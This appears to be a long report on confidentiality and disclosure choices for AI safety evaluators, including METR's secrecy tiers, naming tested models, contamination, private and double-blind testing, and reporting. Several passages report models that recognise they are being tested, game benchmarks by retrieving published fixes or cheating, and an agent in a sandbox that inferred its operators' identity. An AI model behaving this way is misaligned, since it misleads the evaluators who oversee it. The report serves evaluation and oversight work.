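Numbered tiers wrongly suggest a single order of trust, with the developer at the top, so an evaluator should decide what to share with each audience separately, as the Canadian guidance allows. The developer needs the exact prompt that defeats its safeguards, which another evaluator may have no reason to see. But few evaluators would give the developer their private test questions, because of the risk of contamination, while a government institute could safely use the same questions to check the result.

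### Who may know, and who decides

An evaluator also has to decide which of its own staff may see a given piece of information. METR has six confidentiality levels, ranging from public to siloed, which restricts information to the people on one project. Information about an unreleased model, including its abilities, the test dates and its developer's name, is at the siloed end. METR gives each such model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when both people in a conversation know which model it is, and they call the developer "the playful-panda lab".

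At METR, only the researchers on an evaluation can query the model or read its answers. METR's agent software is public and its core team can read the analysis code, so METR makes a secret copy of both for each evaluation. Otherwise, a small change to the shared code could show colleagues which model was coming. METR also puts the confidentiality level in the names of documents and chat channels so that staff don't have to remember it. It trains new employees by asking them awkward questions in a live rehearsal.

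Conjecture gave a simple mathematical argument for limiting who knows a secret. If each person keeps it with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* people all keep it with probability *pⁿ*. For 30 people who are each 95% reliable, this is 21%. If five of them know, it rises to 77%. People's mistakes aren't independent, since one wrongly shared folder can expose everybody's work, but the calculation shows why trustworthy staff aren't enough. However, restricting access also means that fewer colleagues can spot errors in the evaluation.

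In its public description of its system, METR doesn't explain who assigns the levels. Conjecture had detailed rules for this. A coordinator knew every secret, and each restricted project had a document that listed who knew about it and what they could mention to others. Anyone could ask to start a project in secret, and the coordinator had to justify a refusal. Publishing something from a restricted project required the agreement of all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. The company planned to review the policy every quarter, when project leaders could update their lists.

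These rules made it easier to keep information secret than to publish it. That may suit a company that worries about speeding up AI, but an evaluator exists to inform other people. If any team member can block publication, the most cautious person decides, and if any member can publish, the least cautious one does. It is better for one named person to decide, preferably someone who doesn't manage the relationship with the developer. An evaluator could also reverse Conjecture's default, so that anyone who wants to restrict an item must give a reason, and most restrictions lapse unless someone renews them. Information that could help cause mass casualties should be an exception.

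### Leaks by inference

Readers can sometimes work out a restricted fact from what an evaluator says openly. METR warns its staff not to confirm that they *lack* access to a model, because this reveals information by exclusion. Suppose four companies each have an unreleased model, and an evaluator has access to one of the four. If a journalist asks about all of them, and staff truthfully deny having access to three but decline to comment on the fourth, the journalist can infer that they have access to the fourth. To prevent this, staff have to decline to comment on all four.

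They also have to do so consistently. Suppose staff always decline to comment when they have access, but decline only half the time when they don't. Before asking about a particular model, the journalist thinks there is a 25% chance that the evaluator has it. After a "no comment", the chance is

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 40%.

METR also tells staff to avoid sweeping claims such as "no lab is close to this ability", which a listener could take as a hint about unreleased models. Staff may compare specific published results instead. METR's list of possible leaks also includes meeting titles on screens outside conference rooms and bets on public prediction markets about things staff know privately.

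Harmless facts can also become sensitive when combined. In the late 1970s Howard Morland, an American campaigner against nuclear weapons, worked out much of the hydrogen bomb's design from encyclopedias, other accessible sources and informal interviews with scientists. When the US government tried to stop a magazine from printing his article, many people took this as evidence that he was at least partly right. An evaluator that urgently asks a blogger to delete a guess about its work would make the same mistake of suggesting that the guess is at least partly right.

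AI makes this kind of detective work easier. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had run an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. In October AISI published a test of whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited information, such as a paper. If they can do this reliably, publishing an outline of a method reveals more than it used to.

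ISED advises evaluators to analyse what readers could infer from information about attacks on safeguards before sharing it. One way is to ask a colleague who doesn't know the restricted facts to guess them from the draft report, the evaluator's earlier reports and the developer's public documents. An AI model could try too, if the evaluator can use one without exposing the draft.

If an evaluator chooses a disclosure tier based on the result, the choice can reveal the result. Regular readers will notice if an evaluator names the subfield of biology in every reassuring report and omits it from an alarming one. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts want more openness when an evaluator claims that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to be able to check that claim. This is sensible, but it widens the gap in detail between reassuring and alarming reports. An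 evaluator should decide before the test what it will publish in each case, and assume that readers will understand what the difference means.

### Naming the model

In May 2024 AISI published its first test results, for five publicly available models that it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Green complied with up to 28% of a private set of harmful requests when AISI made no attempt to get round its safeguards. When AISI used its own simple attacks, all four models in that part of the study complied with almost every request at least once in five attempts. AISI gave each developer the detailed findings for its own model.

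Policymakers could learn from this that safeguards were weak across the industry, but a hospital or bank choosing a model couldn't tell which one was Green. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* noted that readers didn't know whether AISI had tested the latest versions, and quoted a BBC editor who was already guessing which models it had left out. The models may not have been hard to identify, because some of the tests were public and an outsider could have run them on the likely candidates and compared the scores.

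AISI didn't explain in its post why it hid the names. Its dependence on the companies for access is a more likely reason than a wish to avoid directing attackers to the weakest model, since attackers could easily have tried all the main ones. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, criticised AISI's dependence on the companies at the time, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*.

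By the end of that year, AISI had published named results for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both from joint tests with its American counterpart. But most of its findings still went to government and the companies, as AISI acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 pooled two years of tests on more than 30 systems and wasn't meant to compare models or developers. In one comparison of two unnamed models, experts needed about 40 times as much effort to defeat the safeguards of "Model B" as those of "Model A", which had come out six months earlier.

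The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gave transparency and public understanding as reasons for publishing. Pooled results serve this purpose by showing the public how fast AI is improving without embarrassing any company. They also let AISI publish some alarming findings. For example, AISI reported that non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). It named no model and withheld the details of its high-risk tasks. But pooling doesn't help people choose between products. AISI found that safeguards varied greatly between providers, and readers couldn't tell which providers had the weak ones.

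In 2026 AISI named the models in its main cyber results. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI reported that Anthropic's model solved 73% of expert-level tasks. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. AISI later published named results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra and, with the American institute, for Kimi K3.

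Naming is easier to justify for cyberattacks than for biology. AISI could follow its Mythos results with useful advice that any organisation could act on within days, such as installing security updates. Few members of the public could do anything comparable about a model that helps with virology.

For biology, the Frontier Model Forum gives conflicting advice on whether to name a public model that has a serious weakness. One passage favours naming any model that is already public, so that outside security experts can help, but another tells evaluators not to name a model if it has an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. The better choice probably depends on how much the name helps an attacker. If only a few leading models exist and anyone can try them all, hiding the name mostly protects the developer. If the weakness is in one of hundreds of obscure models,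 the name is much more useful to an attacker, and the evaluator should wait until the weakness is fixed before naming it.

### What government institutes share with each other

The British and American institutes have much better access to frontier developers than most of their counterparts abroad. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes that they share information with the international network of institutes by default, unless it is sensitive or proprietary, or a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security. The paper recommends withholding such information from the network for the time being, though the institutes might share it with a trusted ally. They should decide unclear cases individually.

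On this basis she would freely share evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of AI incidents and lessons about how to run an institute. Detailed test methods are in the grey area, because techniques that show a model's dangerous abilities could also help someone misuse those abilities. She would withhold proprietary information about models and detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies.

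A test result can change category over time. Pre-release results are too sensitive to share until the developer releases the model, and then they move into the grey area. Thurnherr worries that early sharing could leak valuable information to competitors, and that companies might then stop cooperating with institutes that can't compel them. This risk is real, but a warning is most useful to another government before the model reaches its citizens. An institute could reduce this conflict by asking the developer in advance for permission to share a short warning, without scores or methods, if a result passes an agreed threshold.

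The closest sharing has been between pairs of countries. The UK and the US agreed in April 2024 to share research insights and access to models, according to AISI, and ran their joint tests later that year. AISI and its Australian counterpart agreed in May 2026 to share research findings, and the UK and Germany published a joint statement on AI safety the next month. Larger groups can work together on less sensitive material. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, describes a joint exercise in which network members tested AI agents for problems such as fraud and leaks of personal or other sensitive information.

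The network hasn't settled the general question of what evaluators should and shouldn't share. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed it as open after the network's members met in San Diego in December 2025. The network completed its *Best Practice* guidance in July 2026, but *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, from Australia's Department of Industry, explains that the guidance leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents and studies of whether AI helps people do dangerous work. Decisions about secrecy are hardest for those evaluations.

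National interests make agreement harder. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, announced that the American institute would keep advocating for US interests in the network as well as for good measurement science. Thurnherr also points out that too much sharing could lead all the institutes to use the same methods and so miss the same things.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an unreleased model helps people plan sensitive laboratory work. It asks 40 volunteers with biology degrees to each write a plan, 20 using the model and 20 using only web search. Experts judge nine of the plans written with the model and eight of those written with only web search to be workable, so the model seems to make little difference. The evaluator then sorts ten items for its report.

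A week before publication, a member of staff finds a way of prompting the model that gets past its refusals. The evaluator repeats the study with new volunteers, and this time 16 of the 20 with the model write a workable plan, against eight of the 20 without it. Nothing is public yet, so the evaluator can sort everything again:

| Item | After the first result | After the second result |
|---|---|---|
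| Research question | Public | Public, in broader terms |
| Subfield of biology | Public | Trusted organisations |
| Volunteers' training | Public | Public |
| Name and version of the model | Public at release | Developer and government until repair |
| Main result | Public, with numbers | Public as a risk level; numbers to trusted organisations |
| Limitations | Public | Public |
| Sample task without hazardous details | Public | Trusted organisations |
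| Prompts and tools | Trusted organisations | Developer and government |
| Weaknesses in the safeguards | Developer | Developer and government |
| Full tasks and marking scheme | Evaluator alone | Evaluator alone |

Seven items were public after the first result, but only four are public after the second, two of them in vaguer form. The sample task is no longer public, even without its hazardous details, because a biologist could use it to identify the subfield. The prompts are no longer public because they now contain a working attack. The limitations stay public, and they should include the fact that the first study missed the danger because the evaluator hadn't tried hard enough to elicit it.

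The record for the model's name might read: "Attackers could target this model once it is released, and customers could avoid it. The name is restricted because a working attack exists and there is no repair. The head of research decided this. A review is due on repair, on release or after 60 days, whichever comes first." The Forum's example of 12 months would be far too long here, since the developer may release the model within weeks. If the developer releases it without a repair, the evaluator has a strong case for naming the model and stating the risk level while withholding the attack. The evaluator's agreement with the developer has to allow this.

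Some evaluators would publish more. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* names the subfield, describes the experience of the biologists in its comparison group and reports that leading models matched or beat them on well-documented procedures. But SecureBio was reporting on the abilities of several models, whereas the invented evaluator has found a specific way past one model's safeguards.

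The evaluator could also publish its numbers without the model's name. AISI did this in its trends report, but it had more than 30 systems to pool. If this evaluator works with only one developer, or the developer's system card mentions the study, readers will identify the model immediately. The evaluator should ask to see what the system card will contain before promising anyone that the model is anonymous.

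## How much of a test to reveal

The test itself is often the hardest thing to assign to a disclosure tier. The possible harms of publishing it vary in likelihood and in how much an evaluator must withhold to prevent them.

### Test questions in training data

Published questions and answers spread to other websites, and from there into the training data of later models. A model trained on them recalls some of the answers instead of working them out, so its score rises without a matching gain in ability.

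*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides some of the clearest evidence that models can memorise public tests. Researchers tested four base models, which have been through only the first and largest stage of training. They gave each model a few solved examples and one question from a public test, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some went on to write out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, that were not in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, made by the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems, and copied a misspelling from the original. A DeepSeek model reproduced 9% of it.

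The researchers then marked every reproduced question as wrong and recalculated the models' average scores on 20 tests. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first place to last, while the DeepSeek model lost only 1.5 points. This correction is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised. But it also misses any question that a model memorised but didn't reproduce.

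The same researchers looked for signs of contamination in finished agents, using a set of computer tasks called Terminal-Bench. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated scoring rules while it worked that weren't in its instructions, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. In one music task, it listed the exact vocal ranges that the scoring program would check, but vocal ranges are textbook knowledge, so this match alone proves little. Schaeffer and Räuker, whose study the researchers were repeating, found stronger evidence. Kimi K3.1 kept following a hidden rule even after they had changed the task to contradict it.

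Contamination seems to affect rankings less than scores. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared how 47 public models answered original and reworded questions from four tests. Deliberately training a model on the original questions gave it an advantage of about 19 points on them. But the public models ranked almost the same on both versions (a correlation of 0.997), and none moved more than three places. *GIM* (2026) also reports no sign that any of 47 model configurations had an unfair advantage on its public questions.

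Xiao and Cheng used models from the time of Llama 2 and Llama 3, which are so old that the results provide little evidence about ERNIE. And safety evaluators usually care more about a model's score than its ranking. If contamination adds ten points to every model's score, the order stays the same, but several models may appear to have crossed a threshold for dangerous ability that none has reached.

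Contamination makes a model look safer than it is in a test of whether it refuses harmful requests, because the model may have learned to refuse exactly the requests that were published. Evaluators should therefore guard refusal tests more strictly than tests where contamination makes a model look more dangerous, since a false alarm usually does less harm than false reassurance.

A model can also find published answers during the test. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain examined how Claude Opus 4.8 solved SWE-bench Pro, a set of real bugs that programmers had already fixed in public. In 63% of its successes, the model had retrieved the fix instead of deriving it. Jain's employer, Cursor, sells AI coding tools and used an AI agent to do the audit, so the exact figure deserves some caution. But scores dropped sharply once Cursor restricted internet access and hid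 each project's history. Evaluators can do both without keeping any of the test secret.

### Developers who train for the test

A developer that never trains on the questions can still raise its model's score if it knows what the test is like. It can write thousands of similar tasks, drill the model on the answer format, or guess what the scoring program rewards. The model gets better at that kind of test, and readers assume it has improved more broadly.

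Researchers can measure this by making small changes to familiar tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes an experiment with 89 programming tasks that had new requirements or different starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the changed tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are only an upper estimate of the effect, because some of the changed tasks may have been harder and the experiment included no model known never to have been trained on the originals.

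Repeated testing can inflate a score even if the questions stay secret. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Singh and colleagues, which found that one developer tested 27 private variants of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best result. If 27 variants are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations above the variants' true level. An evaluator can address this by limiting the number of attempts or by publishing how many the developer made.

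*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) compares the problem to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's software detected the official test from the steering wheel's position, the speed and other signs, and weakened the emission controls the rest of the time. The company could do this because it knew the test procedure in detail. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system under test.

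Economic theory gives some support for keeping part of a test secret. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, review models in which one party sets a test and another spends effort on passing it. In one, the examiner announces two possible weightings of the results and picks one at random, so the other party has to spread its effort across everything measured.

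But the case for secrecy weakens if developers respond to a known test by making real improvements, and whether they do depends on the test. Preparing for a broad test of resistance to attacks will probably make a model more resistant, but a developer that learns that the score depends on 50 particular phrases can just block those phrases.

### Models that recognise the test

A model might also behave better during tests, as Volkswagen's software did, without anyone at the developer intending it. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If an evaluator publishes a detailed account of a scenario and a developer unknowingly trains on it, the next model could recognise the same invented company or arrangement of files. It could then behave better than it would with a real user, leading the evaluator to report that it is safe.

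The evidence that published descriptions cause this is weaker than the evidence for contamination. Barnes's account of a model that recognised a METR test from the internet is a single observation. The Kimi results suggest that a model can use detailed knowledge of a particular test from its training, but Kimi used that knowledge to score better, not to hide anything. A model can also recognise a test it has never read about, because invented situations often look artificial.

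Comparing older models with newer ones won't easily separate these explanations, because newer models are also more capable. Xiao and Cheng had the same problem when they studied contamination. In one dataset of 12 models, every model was recent enough that it could have been trained on the published questions for 9 of the 11 tests.

A better experiment would use two equally realistic scenarios that test for the same behaviour. The evaluator would first check that current models behave similarly in both, then publish only one. If later models behave well in the published scenario and badly in the other, publication is a likely cause.

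Until someone has done this, evaluators can reasonably withhold the details that identify a scenario, such as names, files and exact wording, while publishing the behaviour they tested for and the results. Readers lose little without these details. Evaluators should also remove any canary string from the material the model sees, because the model could infer from the string that it is being tested.

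### Help for attackers and better elicitation

A test of dangerous knowledge may need detailed questions about weapons or cyberattacks, with correct answers. Much of that information may already be on the internet, but scattered and mixed with mistakes. An attacker who obtained the test would have a collection that experts had already checked, which could save months of work. Nobody can ethically run an experiment to measure how much this would help an attacker, so the argument for withholding the answers relies on expert judgement. But the possible harm is large enough that full answer keys for such tests should stay private.

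Better elicitation can increase risk indirectly. If an evaluator publishes a way to get more out of a model and other people adopt it, existing models become more capable at harmful tasks as well as useful ones. Developers know their own models well and employ far more people than evaluators do, so an evaluator's method will often add little, although METR's harness did add something for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

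Secrecy about elicitation methods has an unusual drawback because other evaluators need good methods too. If they use worse ones, they will underestimate what models can do and wrongly reassure people. An evaluator could publish ordinary techniques by default and restrict a new one only if it produces a large jump in a dangerous ability. It should still share restricted techniques with other evaluators and government institutes.

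### What secrecy costs

A private test can be wrong without anyone outside the evaluator noticing. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs with automatic checks, shows how much outsiders can find when a test is public. In *SWE-ABS* (2026), researchers wrote stricter checks for 251 of the 500 tasks and rejected 2,184 of 11,041 proposed solutions. The top five agents lost 14.6 points on average, and all of the top 30 changed rank. The researchers used AI to write many of the new checks, so some rejections may be mistaken, but others can examine those too.

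METR (2026) asked software project maintainers to judge AI agents' solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic checks, and the maintainers would have rejected many of them. METR didn't conclude that the agents were incapable of better work, since they might do better with more elicitation or human feedback. But readers who treated the score as a measure of useful software would have been misled. METR could study this because anyone can download the tasks. Private test sets can have faults as well, and Epoch AI had to correct many of the problems in FrontierMath, its mostly unpublished mathematics benchmark.

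Readers of a private test's results have to place a lot of trust in its organiser. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues point out in *P4Bench* that the organiser checks the questions, runs the test, marks the answers and reports the scores. Truong and colleagues worry that an organisation which also sells services to developers could shape its test to favour paying customers. This would be hard to prove, because a slightly unfair selection of questions looks much like an ordinary one.

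Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to help evaluators. In 2023, after reading the final report of an audit by METR (then called ARC), Anthropic concluded that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could give evaluators more access and information instead. The evaluators might then waste time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but they would stay more independent.

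Truong and colleagues propose a compromise in which evaluators publish a test's design and keep its content private. The design includes what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The College Board does this with the American SAT, publishing detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades but keeping its current questions secret.

 

Truong and colleagues would hide scoring rules along with the questions, whereas ISED wants evaluators to publish the formula or code behind a score, including the instructions for any AI model that marks the answers. ISED has the better case, because a score can be hard to interpret without the rules, and an evaluator can explain how it marks a test without revealing the answers. METR's time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, would have meant little without its rule for counting cheating.

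### Ways to release part of a test

An evaluator can choose between several arrangements or combine them:

| Option | Protects against | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Undetected faults and claims nobody can check | Developers train on the test, or its content is dangerous |
| Canary string | Accidental contamination | Someone copies the questions without the marker, or a developer ignores it |
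| Sample tasks | Misunderstanding of what the test involves | The samples are better than the rest |
| Held-out set | Contamination of the main score | The set is too small, differs from the public part or leaks |
| Access on request | Wide circulation, while allowing some outside checks | The evaluator turns away critics, or a recipient leaks the test |
| Delayed release | Contamination before scoring is complete | The content is still dangerous, or the evaluator needs to use it again |
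| Blind testing by a third party | Contamination and bias in how the test is run | Developers stay away, or nobody checks the third party |

A *canary string* is a unique, meaningless sequence of characters that an evaluator puts in every published test file. Developers can search for it and remove those files before training. If a model can later complete the string from its first few characters, its training data almost certainly included the string. But a model that can't complete it may still have trained on a translation, a summary or a forum discussion of the questions. Adding the string takes almost no effort, so evaluators should include it in every release, but they shouldn't rely on it.

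Publishing only sample tasks reveals less of a test. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of language skills, has a public leaderboard and a private test set, and its makers release only illustrative examples that don't count towards the score. Readers can see what kind of questions the test contains, but an evaluator will naturally pick good examples, so they may not be typical.

Choosing the samples at random would help, but outsiders could still learn little about the whole test from a few of them. If they check ten random tasks from a large test and find no faults, as many as 26% of the test's tasks could still be faulty (at 95% confidence, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). They would need to check 59 random tasks and find no faults to bring that limit below 5%.

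A *held-out set* is a group of test items that the evaluator keeps unpublished so that it can measure performance on unseen material. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, has a public set, a private set that determines the leaderboard, and a reserve of 672 items to replace the private set if it leaks. ISED thinks evaluators need to withhold a large proportion of a test, because developers can use the published items to generate similar training material, but it says the right amount is still under debate.

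New questions make a better held-out set than reworded old ones. Xiao and Cheng examined models that had been deliberately trained on reworded questions. Comparing the models' scores on the original and reworded versions didn't reveal the contamination, but the models scored 33 points higher on the reworded questions than on newly written ones.

Access on request lets qualified people inspect tasks that would be unsafe or unwise to publish. But the evaluator chooses who gets access and may prefer friendly reviewers. The evaluator could publish its criteria and the number of requests it has refused, so that readers can judge whether the scheme allows real scrutiny.

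In the simplest form of delayed release, an evaluator keeps the tasks secret until it has scored every model and then publishes them, as with a school exam. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose a sealed exam of this kind and argue that closed tests only delay some of the problems with public ones. To prove that it didn't change the tasks once testing started, the evaluator can publish a *hash* of the files beforehand, which is a short code computed from the files that would almost certainly come out different if anyone altered them. The main drawback is that the evaluator has to write a new test each time. It also has to run some old models on each new test to follow progress over the years.

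### Comparing public and held-out scores

Suppose an evaluator has published 100 questions and kept another 100 of the same kind private. A model answers 80 of the public questions correctly and 60 of the held-out ones, a gap of 20 points. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.063,

or 6.3 points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% interval of about 8 to 32 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

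If the evaluator had kept only 25 questions private and the model had answered 15 of them correctly, the success rates would be the same. But the standard error of the difference between them would rise to 10.6 points, and its interval would run from about −1 to 41 points. The comparison therefore couldn't show whether the public questions had given the model no advantage or a very large one. The held-out score would also be much less precise, with an interval of 41% to 79% instead of 50% to 70%.

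Detecting smaller gaps requires much larger sets. An evaluator would need about 290 questions in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 70%.

Even a clear gap doesn't prove contamination, because the held-out questions may be harder. In Xiao and Cheng's data, models with no special training on one of the tests scored about 21 points higher on its original questions than on the reworded ones, because the rewording made them harder. An evaluator can check for this with a reference model that finished training before the questions came out.

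If the reference model correctly answers 78 of the 100 public questions and 74 of the 100 held-out ones, its gap of 4 points suggests that the held-out set is slightly harder. That leaves 16 of the first model's 20 points unexplained. But the reference model's scores are uncertain too. If the evaluator treats all four scores as independent, the interval for the remaining 16 points is about −1 to 33, so the result is no longer clear. Comparing the two models question by question or adding more reference models would usually narrow the interval.

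*MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. Models scored between 0.8 points lower and 9.6 points higher on the public half. Since nearly every model did better on the public tasks, those tasks may just be a little easier. OpenAI's models had an average gap of 8.4 points, against 3.8 for open-source models, but the researchers treated this as a reason to look further, not as evidence of contamination. Evaluators should report such gaps in the same way, and include both scores, the interval and how they divided the questions.

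### Blind testing by a third party

In July 2026 NIST (2026) launched a programme that tests AI models on data their developers can't see. Researchers and other organisations contribute a dataset and a task, and learn how well leading models perform the task. Developers submit models and learn how their models compare with others. NIST publishes each model's name and scores, with a measure of uncertainty. According to its *FAQs*, NIST protects both the data and the models as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive material that isn't secret.

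The arrangement suits data that its owners don't want to publish. Truong and colleagues describe how NIST has long used it for face recognition tests, keeping the test images secret while publishing its protocols and detailed results.

The AI programme is still small. It started with three tasks, in quantum science, genomics and the analysis of public safety videos, and results for one model. None of the tasks tests for dangerous behaviour. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks but will accept very few in the first phase, and it warns that results on the current tasks may not carry over to others.

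Taking part is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can stay away. Readers still have to trust whoever runs the test, although NIST doesn't sell models and has less reason than a developer to favour one.

### Private tests on a developer's computers

Blind testing works only if the developer can't see the questions sent to the model. Most outside evaluators use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send prompts to the developer's computers, so the developer receives every question in readable form. The developer could keep the questions in its logs and later train on them, perhaps unintentionally.

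This has already affected what evaluators are willing to test. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Its makers tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set, because they didn't want to expose their fully private puzzles to a commercial API.

The usual protection is *zero data retention*, the promise that OpenAI makes to some outside testers not to store their prompts or the model's answers. It makes accidental training on the questions much less likely, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator can verify it. Evaluators can limit the damage by recording which developers have received each question and keeping a reserve that they never send to any developer's API. If a model does much better on the exposed questions than on the reserve, something may have leaked. (To find out, the evaluator has to use up part of the reserve or run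 it somewhere that the developer can't see.)

Developers have secrets to protect as well. Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict with sets. Let *P*ₘ be the information that the developer wants to hide and *R*ₑ the information that the evaluator needs from it. Let *P*ₑ be what the evaluator wants to hide and *R*ₘ what the developer needs from the evaluator. The two sides have a *mutual privacy* problem if

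*P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ ≠ ∅ and *P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ ≠ ∅,

which means that each side needs something that the other wants to hide. For example, the evaluator may need details of the training data to interpret a result. The developer may want to watch the evaluator's prompts to make sure that it keeps to the agreed rules, but this would reveal the test.

Giving the evaluator the model would solve the evaluator's problem, but developers rarely agree because a stolen copy could be extremely damaging. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary that sees both sides' secrets and tells each only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but both sides would have to trust the same organisation, and the developer would have to give up some control.

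Cryptography might reduce the need for trust. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. Zhao and colleagues propose using such proofs for private mathematics tests, so that the public doesn't have to take the organiser's word for the results. These proofs can show that someone carried out a calculation correctly, but not that the questions were a sensible way to measure danger.

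### Double-blind testing

The most developed technical proposal uses a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. The developer or the evaluator rents a machine with an enclave and starts the agreed software on it.
2. The chip signs a hash of that software, and both sides check that it matches the version they expected.
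3. The developer uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its questions, both encrypted.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out trade secrets, but the hidden parts can only use approved functions that don't send data out.
5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever the two sides have agreed should get them.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute had tested one of the company's smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in this way. Both sides had real secrets at stake, unlike in an earlier trial by Anthropic and AISI in 2024. That trial used an old public model and public questions, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains.

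Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) wrote in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google could not see the evaluators' prompts. The technical report by Trask and colleagues, many of whom also work at Google, is more cautious. Replacing Google's proprietary code would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI agreed to a test in which nobody outside Google could inspect all the code. The machine ran in Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the report on what software it was running. The evaluators therefore still had to trust Google, though probably less than with an ordinary API.

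Enclaves also have weaknesses. *Attestable Audits* (2025) lists several known kinds of attack, including some that infer secrets from side effects of a computation. The pilot used a single graphics chip, but the largest models need many. Agents that need the internet would be difficult to test in an environment designed to let nothing out.

Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing costs. An evaluator that gets a model two weeks before release is unlikely to have time for either. For now, it will usually have to rely on a promise of zero data retention and leave its most valuable questions out of the test.

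## Stating what an evaluation could not show

An evaluator that leaves its best questions out of a test, or has only a week with a model, can still publish a useful result if it tells readers what the result doesn't cover. Many published results come with much less information. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a monitoring tool that researchers applied to 101,843 results for 5,816 models, and reports systematic gaps in how people document such results. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the agency's statistical guide, names three common faults in the analysis of AI tests: unstated assumptions, confusion between different meanings of "performance", and poor estimates of uncertainty.

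### What readers need to know

A report should start by stating the purpose of the test, because a score can be good evidence on one question and poor evidence on another. Comparing two models fairly requires the same setup for both, whereas estimating the most a model can do requires the setup that suits it best. The French institute, INESIA, advises evaluators to work out first which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

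Readers need to know which model version, safeguards, harness and token budget the evaluator tested. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a simulated cyberattack in which performance improved by up to 59% when AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and was still improving at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends describing a score like this as a lower bound.

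Weak elicitation can hide a model's ability, so readers need to know how many hours the evaluator spent on elicitation, what it tried and what access it had. They should also know what access it asked for and didn't get, such as a version of the model without safeguards.

Scoring checks can change a result as much as elicitation does. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 6 once people had reviewed the runs and disqualified those in which the model had cheated. Evaluators should report how many runs people read, what they looked for and how the scores changed.

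The remaining items are statistical uncertainty, conflicts of interest and anything withheld. An evaluator can cover the developer's redactions in a redaction summary statement, but it should also mention what it chose to leave out.

### Four standards compared

Four documents from 2025 and 2026 set out what a report should contain. The most detailed is STREAM, a "Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, each with a minimum level and a higher level for full credit. One member of the team is independent, and the rest work at METR, SecureBio, Stanford University and GovAI, a research group on AI governance. They consulted 23 experts, some at frontier companies. STREAM is mainly for developers' reports on their own models, but outside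 evaluators can use it too.

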